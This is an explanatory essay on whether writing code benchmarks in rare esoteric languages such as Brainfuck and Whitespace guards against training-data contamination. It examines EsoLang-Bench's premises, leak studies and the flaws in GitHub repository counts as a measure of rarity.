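# Rare Programming Languages as a Control for Benchmark Contamination in Language Models

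## Benchmark contamination and rare programming languages: the basics

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training includes material that raises its score on a test without giving it the ability the test was designed to measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI developers use to compare systems. Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web, where benchmark questions and their answers often appear.

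Contamination has badly affected programming tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers routinely reported scores on it when announcing new models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the test "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different one.

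Some benchmark designers have responded by setting problems in programming languages that few people use, reasoning that a model cannot have memorised answers that hardly exist. The clearest case is *EsoLang-Bench*, for which Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems and asked models to solve each one in five such languages.

### How a code benchmark works

Each task in a code benchmark has a description of what a program should do and a set of tests to check that it does it. The model writes a program from the description, and software called the harness runs the program on the test inputs and checks the results. Any program that behaves correctly passes, even if it differs from the official solution. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two early benchmarks that recur throughout this field: HumanEval, which has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests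 each, and MBPP, which has 974 entry-level Python problems with three tests each.

Problem M08 of EsoLang-Bench will serve as the running example. It asks for a program that reads a whole number N and prints the Nth Fibonacci number, where the sequence begins 1, 1 and each later term is the sum of the two before it. The test inputs are 1, 2, 5, 7, 10 and 15, and the correct outputs are 1, 1, 5, 13, 55 and 610. In Python the job takes five lines:

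```
n = int(input())
a, b = 1, 1
for i in range(3, n + 1):
    a, b = b, a + b
print(b)
```

The harness compares the program's output with the expected output byte for byte, and a model gets credit for M08 only if its program passes all six tests.

These tests are "hidden" only in that the first prompt omits them. Sharma and Chopra publish them with the dataset to let others check the results, so later models may train on them. When the experiment allows several attempts, the model also receives the inputs and expected outputs after each failed run. Because there are only six tests, a program could pass M08 by looking up six stored answers instead of computing Fibonacci numbers.

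### Five esoteric languages

An esoteric language is a programming language whose author designed it as a joke, puzzle or experiment and not for practical use. The best known is Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993. A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells, each of which holds a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. There are eight commands. `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` add or subtract one, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one, and a pair of square brackets repeats the commands between them for as long as the current cell is not zero. This program prints the letter A:

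```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

The program puts 8 in the first cell and then runs a loop eight times. Each pass adds 8 to the second cell and subtracts 1 from the first. This brings the second cell to 64, and adding 1 more gives 65, the character code for A.

Programs in Befunge-98, a version of a language that Chris Pressey created in 1993, lie on a two-dimensional grid. A pointer travels up, down, left or right across the grid and executes each character it meets. The data sit on a stack, a pile from which the program takes items off the top. Sharma and Chopra give this example, which prints "Hello World!":

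```
"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@
```

The quoted text puts the letters on the stack in reverse, so that H ends on top. The pointer turns left at `_` if letters remain; otherwise it goes right to `@`, which ends the program. On its way left, it crosses the comma, which prints the top letter, and then reaches `>`, which sends it right again. The `#` makes the pointer skip the next character, so the comma prints only when the pointer is moving left.

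Whitespace (Edwin Brady and Chris Morris, 2003) also uses a stack, but only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning in it, so a correct program looks like a blank page. Unlambda (David Madore, 1999) has no variables. A program applies functions to other functions, starting from a few basic ones named `s`, `k` and `i`, and the programmer has to build even the number 3 out of them. A program in Shakespeare (Karl Wiberg and Jon Åslund, 2001) is the script of a play. The characters are the variables, and the compliments and insults they exchange set their values.

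All five languages are Turing-complete, which means that, given enough memory and time, a program in any of them can carry out any computation that a program in another language can. A very simple machine with a few counters, commands to add and subtract one, and a jump that depends on whether a counter is at zero can do everything a modern computer can, only far more slowly. Brainfuck's cells and brackets are enough to simulate such a machine, so every Python program has a Brainfuck equivalent that solves the same problem.

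Turing-completeness is a weak guarantee that the tasks are feasible, because it sets no limit on how long or awkward the equivalent program may be. In M08, for example, the last test has the answer 610, but a Brainfuck cell holds at most 255, so the program must spread its numbers over several cells. It must also turn typed digits into a number and the result back into digits, which Python does with `int` and `print`. Turing-completeness also assumes unlimited time, while the benchmark's interpreter (the software that runs the code) stops a Befunge-98 program after 200,000 steps. Better evidence of feasibility is that one author wrote working solutions to most of the problems across the five languages, using only the documentation that the models get.

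### How answers get into training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and public code. In post-training, it learns from a smaller set of chosen examples and from tasks that it is rewarded for completing, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Benchmark answers can get into the training data at either stage.

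Benchmark problems can enter pre-training data without anyone intending it. People post the problems and solutions on public sites, and the collectors of training text pick them up. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues found direct evidence of this in base models, the versions that exist before post-training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one HumanEval problem, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the test's next problems in order, with the official solutions and a spelling mistake ("examble") from one of the originals. It reproduced 96.3% of the test's problems this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

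Benchmark problems can also leak into post-training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, appeared word for word among the reward tasks, an error the developers have since fixed. The researchers also found duplicates of every MBPP problem in both the pre-training and post-training data. Most of these duplicates were worded differently from the test problem but had a solution that also solves it.

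Hidden tests can also leak. Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a four-part harmony task, and it listed four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests.

### Four kinds of exposure

Four different things go by the name of contamination, and each would help a model with M08 in Brainfuck in its own way.

Language exposure is training on any code or documentation for the test's programming language. A model could learn from Brainfuck code what the eight commands do and how programmers usually copy a cell or print a multi-digit number, but it would learn nothing about Fibonacci numbers. Training on Python code would not count as contamination on HumanEval, because HumanEval measures the ability to write Python. Language exposure does count on EsoLang-Bench, because Sharma and Chopra want to know how well models apply their problem-solving to languages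 they weren't trained on.

Problem exposure is training on the test's problems in any programming language. Fibonacci programs in Python are common in programming courses, so any large model has presumably trained on M08 many times. It can learn the method from those programs (keep the last two terms, add them, repeat), but it still has to write the program in Brainfuck. If the training data include the benchmark's own files, it has also trained on the six test cases.

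Solution exposure means that the training data contain solutions to the test's problems in the test's own language, here a Brainfuck program that reads N and prints the Nth Fibonacci number. A model could then pass by memorisation, reproducing a training example or something close to it instead of working out the answer.

Targeted training is training meant to raise a model's score on a benchmark or on its kind of task. A developer could generate thousands of small Brainfuck exercises, run the model's attempts through an interpreter and reward the ones that pass. M08 need not be among the exercises. The model would gain a real skill in Brainfuck, but its score would no longer measure how well it handles an unfamiliar language. Qin and colleagues make a similar distinction for benchmarks in general, using "benchleaking" for test items entering the training data and "benchmaxxing" for tuning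 a model towards a benchmark without the test items.

*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these differences matter. The team tested LLaMA and StarCoder, two older models with public training data, on sets of 100 items whose task, answer or both appeared in that data. For comparison, they renamed the functions and variables in the same items so that the exact text was new to the model. When the training data contained a Java function that the model had to translate into C#, scores on the original and renamed items did not differ significantly. When the data contained a description alongside its code, scores for writing the code were 5.62% to 21.82% higher on the original items.

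The Java-to-C# case is the closest example here to a model that has trained on Fibonacci in Python and must write it in Brainfuck, but it is weak evidence about that situation. Renaming variables doesn't make the underlying method less familiar, so the comparison can detect recall of a particular text but not knowledge of an algorithm. The scores also measured the output's similarity to a reference answer, and nobody ran the programs.

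### How much contamination raises code scores

For a cleaner measurement, researchers need to train a model on the test problems themselves. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They split a set of MBPP problems in half, trained the model further on one half (210 problems) with worked answers from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. In another run, they used synthetic rewordings with the same logic instead of the exact problems. They used HumanEval to check whether any gain carried over to other Python problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points.

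| Extra training | MBPP, half used in training | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact problems | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Reworded problems | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar problems, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on exact copies added 16.6 points on the half of the problems the model had trained on and 2.4 points on the other half. The smaller gain could be chance, and this is the pattern memorisation would produce. Rewordings added less on the training half but helped on both halves. They also raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, so some of the gain from rewordings was probably a real improvement at writing short Python functions. Since Olmo 3 had already trained on duplicates of every MBPP problem, the experiment measures the effect of further exposure and may understate the effect of a first exposure.

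Qin and colleagues instead put an upper limit on the inflation by recomputing each model's scores, counting every problem the model could recite as wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 100 to 3.66 on HumanEval. Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among four models. The true inflation must be smaller, and perhaps much smaller on HumanEval, where the problems are easy enough that a model could well solve many of those it can recite without having memorized them.

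Contamination seems to inflate scores more on harder bug-fixing tasks. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), excluding contaminated cases lowered the scores of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified by more than 20% on tasks that take one to four hours, and by less than 10% on tasks that take up to an hour.

### The usual controls

Three controls for contamination are common. Filtering means deleting passages that overlap with benchmark items from the training data before training starts. A benchmark with rolling release, such as LiveCodeBench, keeps adding problems, so testers can score a model on problems published after its training data was collected. A private test set stays off the public web, like the part of Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* that comes from commercial code.

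The evidence so far suggests that filtering works poorly. Most filters look for matching strings of text, and a reworded problem may have none. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters over the duplicates they had found. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and all the filters together caught 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates. Some developers therefore also remove suspect problems at the scoring stage. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged problems from its headline figures.

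None of these controls changes the language of the answer. A test in Brainfuck does, but it keeps familiar problems, so it doesn't reduce problem exposure. Any protection it offers must come from the scarcity of Brainfuck code, which would limit language exposure and solution exposure, and from developers' lack of interest in targeted training.

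## The argument that rarity protects a benchmark

The argument for testing models in rare programming languages starts from how little code exists and ends with what a score means. Sharma and Chopra give the fullest statement of it. They don't number their claims, but the reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Little public code exists in the language, so models have had little language exposure.
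2. Nobody deploys software written in the language, so no developer has a reason to do targeted training for it.
3. A model that solves a problem in the language therefore can't have memorised the solution.
4. The same models solve the same problems easily in Python, so the gap between the two scores measures how well they generalise to an unfamiliar language.

### What each premise covers

Premise 1 is that the models have had little exposure to the five languages. It uses public code as a stand-in for training data, because the developers of the leading models don't publish what they train on. The premise allows for some exposure, since even Shakespeare, the rarest of the five, has a few public projects.

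Premise 2 is about targeted training. Counting public code cannot rule out such training, because developers can generate their own exercises and only the lack of a motive would stop them.

Premise 3, about solution exposure, doesn't quite follow from the other two. Whether a model can recite a program depends more on how often that program appeared in its training data than on how much code the language has in total. Problem E01 is to print "Hello World!", the usual first example in programming tutorials, so a language with very little code could still have many copies of that program. A Brainfuck solution to M08, the Fibonacci problem, is presumably much harder to find, so the premise is more likely to hold for some problems than for others.

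One success in the March paper involved little reasoning. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a model that can edit files, run programs and react to the results. It solved E01 in Brainfuck at the first attempt by taking a Hello World program from the solved examples in its prompt. Sharma and Chopra call this "direct pattern retrieval". It wasn't memorisation, because the program came from the prompt and not from training.

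In the same analysis, Sharma and Chopra attribute Codex's inability to add two integers to the scarcity of routines for reading and printing decimal numbers. They estimate that fewer than 0.1% of the Brainfuck programs online contain such routines. If Codex fails because its training data lacks the relevant patterns, some of its successes may depend on patterns that do occur in public Brainfuck code.

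The May version has the same weakness. Every prompt includes documentation, and the Brainfuck documentation contains a Hello World program. The few-shot prompts add three solved programs, which for Brainfuck are solutions to the benchmark's own problems E01, E02 and E04: print "Hello World!", echo a line and add two integers.

Premise 4 is about how to interpret the difference between two scores, and it doesn't exclude any kind of exposure. It depends on the Python score being a fair baseline, but Python is where solution exposure is greatest. If a model reproduces some of its Python answers from memory, the gap will be wider than unfamiliarity with Brainfuck alone would make it.

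None of the four premises rules out prior exposure to the problems. The 80 problems include factorials, greatest common divisors, balanced parentheses and the Josephus problem, all of which are standard exercises in programming courses. This familiarity supports premise 4, because if a model didn't know how to compute Fibonacci numbers, its failure on M08 in Brainfuck would not be evidence of how well it can use Brainfuck. However, familiarity also limits what a success shows. The model can apply a known method in a language it hardly knows, but it may not have been able to work out the method itself.

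How much the premises matter also depends on the score. Contamination raises scores, so a benchmark designer doesn't need to rule it out when models fail. In the March and May results the models failed almost everything, so premises 1 to 3 mattered little. They became important in June, when *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported that one coding agent had solved nearly every problem in four of the five languages.

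### What changed between March and May

Sharma and Chopra's May revision keeps the five languages and the 80 problems but makes weaker claims about contamination.

In a March abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, Sharma and Chopra applied the economic argument to pre-training, citing the languages' "economic irrationality for pre-training". They also argued that training on such languages would make models worse at mainstream ones. If they were right, developers would deliberately exclude the languages, and language exposure would be close to nil. The claim was weak because a developer who gathers public code in bulk picks up Brainfuck along with everything else, at almost no cost.

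In May, Sharma and Chopra wrote instead that the languages' lack of practical value "makes targeted inclusion in post-training data economically irrational". This claim is easier to defend, since someone has to choose or build post-training tasks. But they no longer claim that developers deliberately leave these languages out of pre-training, so premise 1 now rests only on counts of public code. The measure of rarity also changed. The conference abstract says the languages have "1,000–100,000× less training data than Python". In the May version, Sharma and Chopra compare numbers of public repositories and admit that they can't see the training data of closed models.

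The claim about successes also became weaker. In March, Sharma and Chopra held that success "can only come from genuine reasoning transfer", but in May they called large-scale contamination unlikely. Unlikely contamination could still explain a particular success, so the May claim doesn't establish that any single solved problem came from reasoning. It also doesn't cover small-scale contamination, which would matter most here. No model in the May results solved more than nine of the 80 problems in any language, so a handful of memorised programs could make up much of a score.

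The May version also describes the protection as "strongest at release" and weaker as computing power grows. Sharma and Chopra scheduled refreshes every six months from 1 November 2026, each with at least 40 new private problems. In doing so, they gave up the claim that rarity is enough by itself, since they also rely on fresh problems and secrecy, as LiveCodeBench and SWE-Bench Pro already do in common languages.

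The revision keeps some of the earlier confidence. A table comparing code benchmarks lists EsoLang-Bench's contamination control as "by-construction", and the introduction says that surface-form memorisation of the language cannot solve the benchmark. Neither statement fits well with a protection that is probable and temporary.

Premise 4, however, has better support in the May version. The March version compared its results with scores of 85% to 95% on standard benchmarks such as HumanEval, which contain different problems. For the May version, Sharma and Chopra tested models on their own 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, and the top models solved all of them. This answers the objection that the problems are too hard or the harness is broken. They also removed the test cases from the first prompt, which in March had listed inputs with their expected outputs.

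Sharma and Chopra have also changed their interpretation of the gap. In the March wording on the project's website, they said that code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". A low score in Brainfuck can't establish that conclusion about Python scores, because a programmer may be very good at Python and hopeless at Brainfuck. In the May version, they ask only how well models apply their problem-solving to languages outside their training.

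By June the claim had narrowed again. Sharma and colleagues call the languages "controlled proxies for unfamiliar executable interfaces", such as a company's internal configuration language. They attribute the difficulty to expressing and debugging a solution in the new language rather than finding one. Under this version of the claim, the agent can already know every problem, as long as it has to learn most of the language during the session. Premise 1 still matters, but the claim depends much less on premise 3.

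### An earlier version: translating Kalamang

Researchers had already applied the same reasoning to human languages. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a test of translation between English and Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts. The prompt contains a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. Since models had presumably never trained on Kalamang, any ability to translate it had to come from those materials. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) reports that the models of the time could translate a fair amount but did worse than a person who didn't speak Kalamang and worked from the same materials.

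In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the book in two to test whether the models had learned Kalamang grammar from it. One part held the Kalamang words and sentences that come with English translations, which make up less than a fifth of the text. The other held the grammatical explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation.

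| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English and nearly as well for translating into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.6-point gap to vocabulary, because the whole book contains more of the words in the test sentences, and scores across all their prompts rose with the number of those words in the prompt. A small translation model they trained on the book's example sentences scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the entire book.

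Later work mostly supports this. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) cites an experiment by Hus and Anastasopoulos in which grammar books produced only modest gains across 16 languages. Petty and colleagues partly disagree. They gave models the complete rules of invented languages and found that GPT-5 translated almost perfectly when the grammar was small and the sentences were short. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the size required for a human language. So models can follow a written grammar, but perhaps not one as large as Kalamang's.

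Kalamang's rarity ruled out memorisation, as the designers intended. The low scores without any materials suggest that Gemini knew very little of the language. In Nepali, which it had trained on, it scored 42.5 with no materials, and a grammar book raised that by only 0.1. But ruling out memorisation didn't show which ability had produced the gains on Kalamang. To find out, Aycock and colleagues had to remove parts of the prompt. EsoLang-Bench includes the documentation in every prompt, so its scores can't separate what a model already knew about Brainfuck from what it had just read.

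A more recent experiment on Kalamang bears on premise 2. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to translate other little-documented languages. Each prompt supplied dictionary entries, translated sentences and, where available, passages of grammar, and the model was rewarded for overlap with the reference translation. Its score for translating English into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6 on chrF, a similar scale, although the training included no Kalamang. The source of the gain fits the earlier finding. When models were trained and tested without one of the materials, the score fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the translated sentences and 1.5 without the grammar.

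A developer can therefore train a model specifically for this kind of task without using the rare language at all. Premise 2 covers only the commercial value of Brainfuck, which is negligible. The ability to work from documentation in an unfamiliar language is worth much more, as Sharma and colleagues imply when they point to companies' internal languages. Whether such training would count as contamination is debatable, because the model would gain something close to the ability that EsoLang-Bench is meant to measure. But a high score would no longer show that models acquire this ability without training for it.

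### Rare, hard and new

Rarity makes it less likely that a model has trained on the answers. People often confuse a language's rarity with how hard it is to program in or how new it is.

A hard language takes a lot of work even for someone who knows it well. Problem E04 is to add two integers, which takes one line of Python. Sharma and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed. More Brainfuck in the training data might have helped, but any author of that program has to keep track of signs, digits and the pointer's position without named variables.

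The social media user jaseg (2026) raised this as an objection to EsoLang-Bench, noting that nobody had checked how much harder the problems become for humans. Sharma and Chopra report no human baseline. A useful one would need programmers fluent in these languages, because beginners would struggle with the unfamiliarity and the difficulty at once, just as the models do.

In May, Sharma and Chopra said the languages' deliberately exotic syntax was a more important reason for the low scores than scarcity. They thereby conceded that the gap in premise 4 has at least two causes. An appendix nevertheless argues that scarcity is the decisive one, because AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and models do well in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. Neither comparison establishes this. Olympiad results show that AI can solve hard problems,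 but not that it can solve easy problems in a notation that makes them laborious. Rust is both more common than Brainfuck and far easier to use. Sharma and Chopra accept that a proper test would need an artificial language whose syntax stays equally complex while the amount of training varies.

Rarity and difficulty don't always go together. In the June experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as a coding agent, solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has many more public repositories. A language can also be extremely rare and easy. If someone replaced Python's keywords with made-up words, no code would exist in the new language, but a model with a short glossary could probably recite a Python solution and swap the words, so rarity would give no real protection. Preventing this requires a language whose structure is very different from Python's, which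 tends to make the language hard. This is why the two explanations are so difficult to separate on EsoLang-Bench.

A new language has no public code. Petty and colleagues generated the vocabulary of their languages from scratch, so no model could have trained on them. They could also make the task harder or easier by changing the number of rules or the length of the sentences, while exposure to the language stayed at zero. Brainfuck has more than thirty years of programs, tutorials and interpreters, so the most a researcher can claim is that a model trained on little of it.

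A language doesn't stay new, however. The Kalamang grammar came out in 2022 under an open licence. Researchers who tested models on it in 2023 could reasonably assume that the language was new to the models, but someone testing a 2026 model can't. Using a new language also doesn't prevent problem exposure.

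## How the rarity of a language is measured

Sharma and Chopra measure how rare a language is by counting its repositories, or project folders, on GitHub, the largest site for publishing code. The scarcity ratio is the number of Python repositories divided by the number for the rarer language. Repository counts are only a rough guide to how much of a language a model trained on, which is what matters for contamination.

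### The March and May counts

In March, Sharma and Chopra measured rarity by GitHub search counts but did not give their search terms. They reported more than 10 million repositories for Python and 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer for each esoteric language, which would mean about 100 to 10,000 repositories each. On the project's website, they put the smallest ratio at 5,000 instead of 1,000.

For the May version, Sharma and Chopra counted topic tags, which are keywords that owners can attach to their repositories. GitHub's page for each tag lists the repositories that carry it and shows their total number. They copied these totals on 4 May 2026, and dividing them gives the ratios below.

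| Language | Repositories with the tag | Scarcity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 1 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 338 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 5,477 |
| Befunge | 86 | 7,960 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 27,384 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 62,236 |

Brainfuck's ratio of 338 is below the March minimum of 1,000, while the other four languages remain within the March range. The change of method cut Python's total from over 10 million to 684,596. Dividing 10 million by Brainfuck's 2,028 tags gives about 4,900, so the website's figure of 5,000 may have come from comparing a search count for Python with something like a tag count for Brainfuck.

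The new method also changed the order of the languages. In March, Sharma and Chopra described a sharp drop in ability for languages with fewer than 200 repositories, namely Whitespace and Unlambda. Counted by tags, Befunge and Shakespeare also have fewer than 200, but the models did best in Befunge and solved a few easy problems in Shakespeare. An appendix to the May version calls Whitespace "one of the deepest-scarcity languages in our set", although it has more tagged repositories than any other language in the set except Brainfuck.

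Another weakness of the ratio is that it changes with the number of Python repositories. If that number doubled, every ratio in the table would double, but models would have the same amount of Brainfuck code to train on. The absolute amount of code in a language is a better guide to whether a model could have learned the language or memorised an answer.

### Whether tags undercount every language equally

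Sharma and Chopra accept that tag counts are too low, because tagging is optional. They argue that the ratios still hold because they counted every language in the same way. But this is true only if owners tag the same share of projects in every language. If they don't, the ratio needs a correction:

```
true ratio = tag ratio × (tagged share of rare-language projects
                          ÷ tagged share of Python projects)
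```

About 3.2% of public Python repositories on GitHub have the `python` tag. This estimate divides the 684,596 repositories with the tag by the 21.5 million public Python repositories on GitHub on 2 July 2025. The 21.5 million figure comes from *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026), which studied how well models write code in two new languages, Gleam and MoonBit. The true share is probably a little lower, because the number of Python repositories will have grown in the ten months between the two counts and some tagged projects are mainly in other languages.

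The share of Brainfuck projects that carry the tag is unknown. If, for illustration, half of them did, there would be 4,056 in total, and the true ratio would be about 5,300 instead of 338. The same assumption would multiply every ratio in the table by about 16, raising Befunge's to 125,000 and Shakespeare's to nearly a million.

If Sharma and Chopra are right that the undercount is uniform, only 3.2% of Brainfuck projects carry the tag, and GitHub has about 64,000 Brainfuck projects in total. That would be nearly three times the 22,200 repositories that Giagnorio and colleagues list for Racket, a language used in teaching and research. The estimate seems high, but it isn't impossible, because writing a Brainfuck interpreter is a popular programming exercise and many people who do it won't bother with tags.

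GitHub's instructions also give some reason to doubt that the undercount is uniform. *Classifying your repository with topics* says that owners type in the tags themselves and can add up to 20. *About topics* suggests tags for a project's purpose, subject area, community or language, and adds that GitHub proposes some tags for public projects, which the owner can accept or reject. GitHub already labels a Python project as Python automatically, so a `python` tag adds little. A Brainfuck interpreter written in Rust is automatically labelled as Rust, so a `brainfuck` tag is one of the few ways to tell visitors that the project is about Brainfuck.

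If this reasoning is right, the May ratios make the esoteric languages look more common than they are, which understates Sharma and Chopra's case. For Brainfuck, the ratio of 5,000 on their website might then be more accurate than the 338 they can document.

The ratio between two languages can change a lot depending on which repositories researchers count, even if they count every language the same way. Giagnorio and colleagues also counted only the repositories with at least ten stars, which are GitHub's form of a bookmark. R is about 2,450 times as common as MoonBit among all repositories (981,000 against 400), but only about 510 times as common among the starred ones (18,000 against 35). R has nearly twice as many repositories as Lua but slightly fewer starred ones. Both counts are valid, but a developer who trains only on popular projects would collect data in proportions closer to those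 of the starred repositories.

The date of the count can matter more than the method. MoonBit had 400 repositories in July 2025 but only 7 before March 2024, the training cutoff of the newest model in that study whose cutoff is known. Gleam grew from 560 to 2,900 over the same period. A count from May 2026 is probably not far off for a model trained a year earlier if the language is Brainfuck, which is more than thirty years old, but it could be badly wrong for a language invented last year.

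### Interpreters, ambiguous tags and copies

A tag shows that a project is related to a language, but not necessarily that it is written in that language. In November 2024, GitHub's *brainfuck* topic page listed 226 repositories labelled as Rust, about a ninth of the number that Sharma and Chopra found under the tag in 2026. The top results were all interpreters, compilers or new languages inspired by Brainfuck. The page for the `befunge` tag was similar in September 2024, with interpreters, editor extensions and mirrors (copies of projects hosted elsewhere).

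A Brainfuck interpreter written in Rust mostly gives a model more Rust to learn from. It still adds some exposure to Brainfuck, because its code has to implement the language's eight commands and its documentation usually explains them. Some interpreters also come with example programs. One GitHub collection has Brainfuck interpreters in several languages and a folder of programs that includes `fibonacci.bf` and `primes.bf`.

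These programs resemble some of the benchmark's problems. `primes.bf` prints the primes up to a limit, and problem H03 in EsoLang-Bench asks how many primes there are up to N. A model that had memorised `primes.bf` would have much of the solution and would need to count the primes instead of printing them. `fibonacci.bf` is similarly close to problem M08. Neither program is necessarily a full solution, but a low repository count does not guarantee that solutions to particular problems are absent.

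The `whitespace` tag is a worse measure because the word also has an ordinary meaning in programming. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects public details of code projects, lists 100 repositories with this tag on its *GitHub topics* page. Most of them trim spaces from text, tidy up code or highlight stray blanks in an editor. Only 26 clearly concern the Whitespace language, and 13 of those are forks (copies of someone else's repository). The forks all belong to two accounts, helvm and esovm, which collect implementations of esoteric languages.

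If the 125 repositories in the May count had the same mix, about 33 would concern Whitespace, and the ratio would rise from 5,477 to about 21,000. Without forks, the count would fall to about 16 and the ratio would rise to about 42,000. These figures are rough because the sample isn't random, but the correction is large enough to put Whitespace below Befunge's 86 again. That would fit the March version, in which Sharma and Chopra named Befunge and Brainfuck as languages with more of an online presence.

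A single project can also count towards two languages. For example, spacey, a Rust project that runs Whitespace programs, seems to appear under both the `brainfuck` and `whitespace` tags. One of the 13 forks is a copy of spacey.

Counting a single tag gives too low a total because some projects use only other tags. Some Befunge projects, for example, use `befunge-93`, the tag for the original version of the language. That tag's GitHub page lists interpreters in Rust, Java, C#, OCaml and Fortran, and any that lack the plain `befunge` tag are missing from the May figure. A misspelled tag, `branfuck`, has two repositories, one of which is a Hello World program in Brainfuck. A careful count would combine all the tags for a language and count each project once.

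Some of these errors matter more than others for the argument about contamination. Counting a text-trimming tool as a Whitespace project makes the language look more common than it is, so the benchmark is safer than the ratio suggests. Missing a folder of real programs makes the language look rarer than it is, so the benchmark is less safe. A designer who relies on rarity should worry more about omissions, and a tag count doesn't show how many there are.

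### Language labels and file endings

GitHub also labels projects by language automatically, which avoids the problem of optional tags. According to GitHub's *About repository languages*, an open-source program called Linguist identifies the language of each file to produce these labels. The page warns that some files are hard to identify and that a project may contain more third-party code than code of its own.

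This affects rare languages most. Linguist's contributor guide on GitHub says that a new file extension should, in most cases, be in use in at least 200 repositories before Linguist supports it. Brainfuck has a label, but a language below this threshold may not, and a search by language would then find nothing even if public programs existed.

Files can also have the wrong language label. Ecosyste.ms lists a repository called `whitespace`, which contains a program that reads numbers from the user and adds them. The program appears to be written in Whitespace but is labelled Witcher Script, a language for modifying a video game, probably because files in both languages can end in `.ws`. It solves much the same problem as E04, so a researcher who searched for code labelled Whitespace would miss one of the programs most likely to help a model with E04.

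File endings also overlap for Brainfuck and Befunge. A list hosted by IGFAE, a Spanish physics institute, gives `.bf` and `.b` for Brainfuck and `.befunge` for Befunge. But the instructions for *BeFun*, a Befunge interpreter on GitHub, use files ending in `.bf`, as do the examples for another Befunge interpreter on GitHub. A count of Brainfuck programs based on `.bf` files would therefore include some Befunge programs.

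A file's contents are a better guide to its language than its name. Brainfuck files consist largely of eight punctuation marks, although they can contain comments in ordinary text, while Befunge files use many more characters. Other languages, such as Piet, which Sharma and Chopra name as a candidate for a future version of EsoLang-Bench, would need a different check. A Piet program is a picture whose blocks of colour are the instructions, so text-based tools would not recognise it as code. Sharma and Chopra nevertheless ask people who propose new languages to document scarcity with the same tag count they used in May.

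### Size, duplicates and code outside GitHub

A repository count gives every project the same weight, whatever its size. The program that adds numbers in Whitespace is in a repository of 2.93 kilobytes. Another repository in the same list, `wspace/corpus`, is a collection of interpreters, compilers and programs for the language. It is 2.27 megabytes, nearly 800 times as large. Not all of that is Whitespace code, but the collection surely contributes more than a single exercise does.

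A small project count is less reassuring when one of the projects is a large collection of programs. If GitHub had only 16 original Whitespace projects, but one was an archive of most known Whitespace programs, a developer would need only that project to obtain most of the known programs.

Copied repositories also make rarity harder to measure. Ecosyste.ms lists a Brainfuck interpreter written in C that has a large folder of example programs and 72 forks. Each fork starts as a full copy, so the raw files on GitHub may contain each example dozens of times. Counting the forks would make Brainfuck code look more varied than it is, but excluding them would hide repetition that makes programs easier to memorise. Whether to count them depends on whether the model's developer removed duplicates before training, and for most leading models outsiders don't know how thoroughly that was done.

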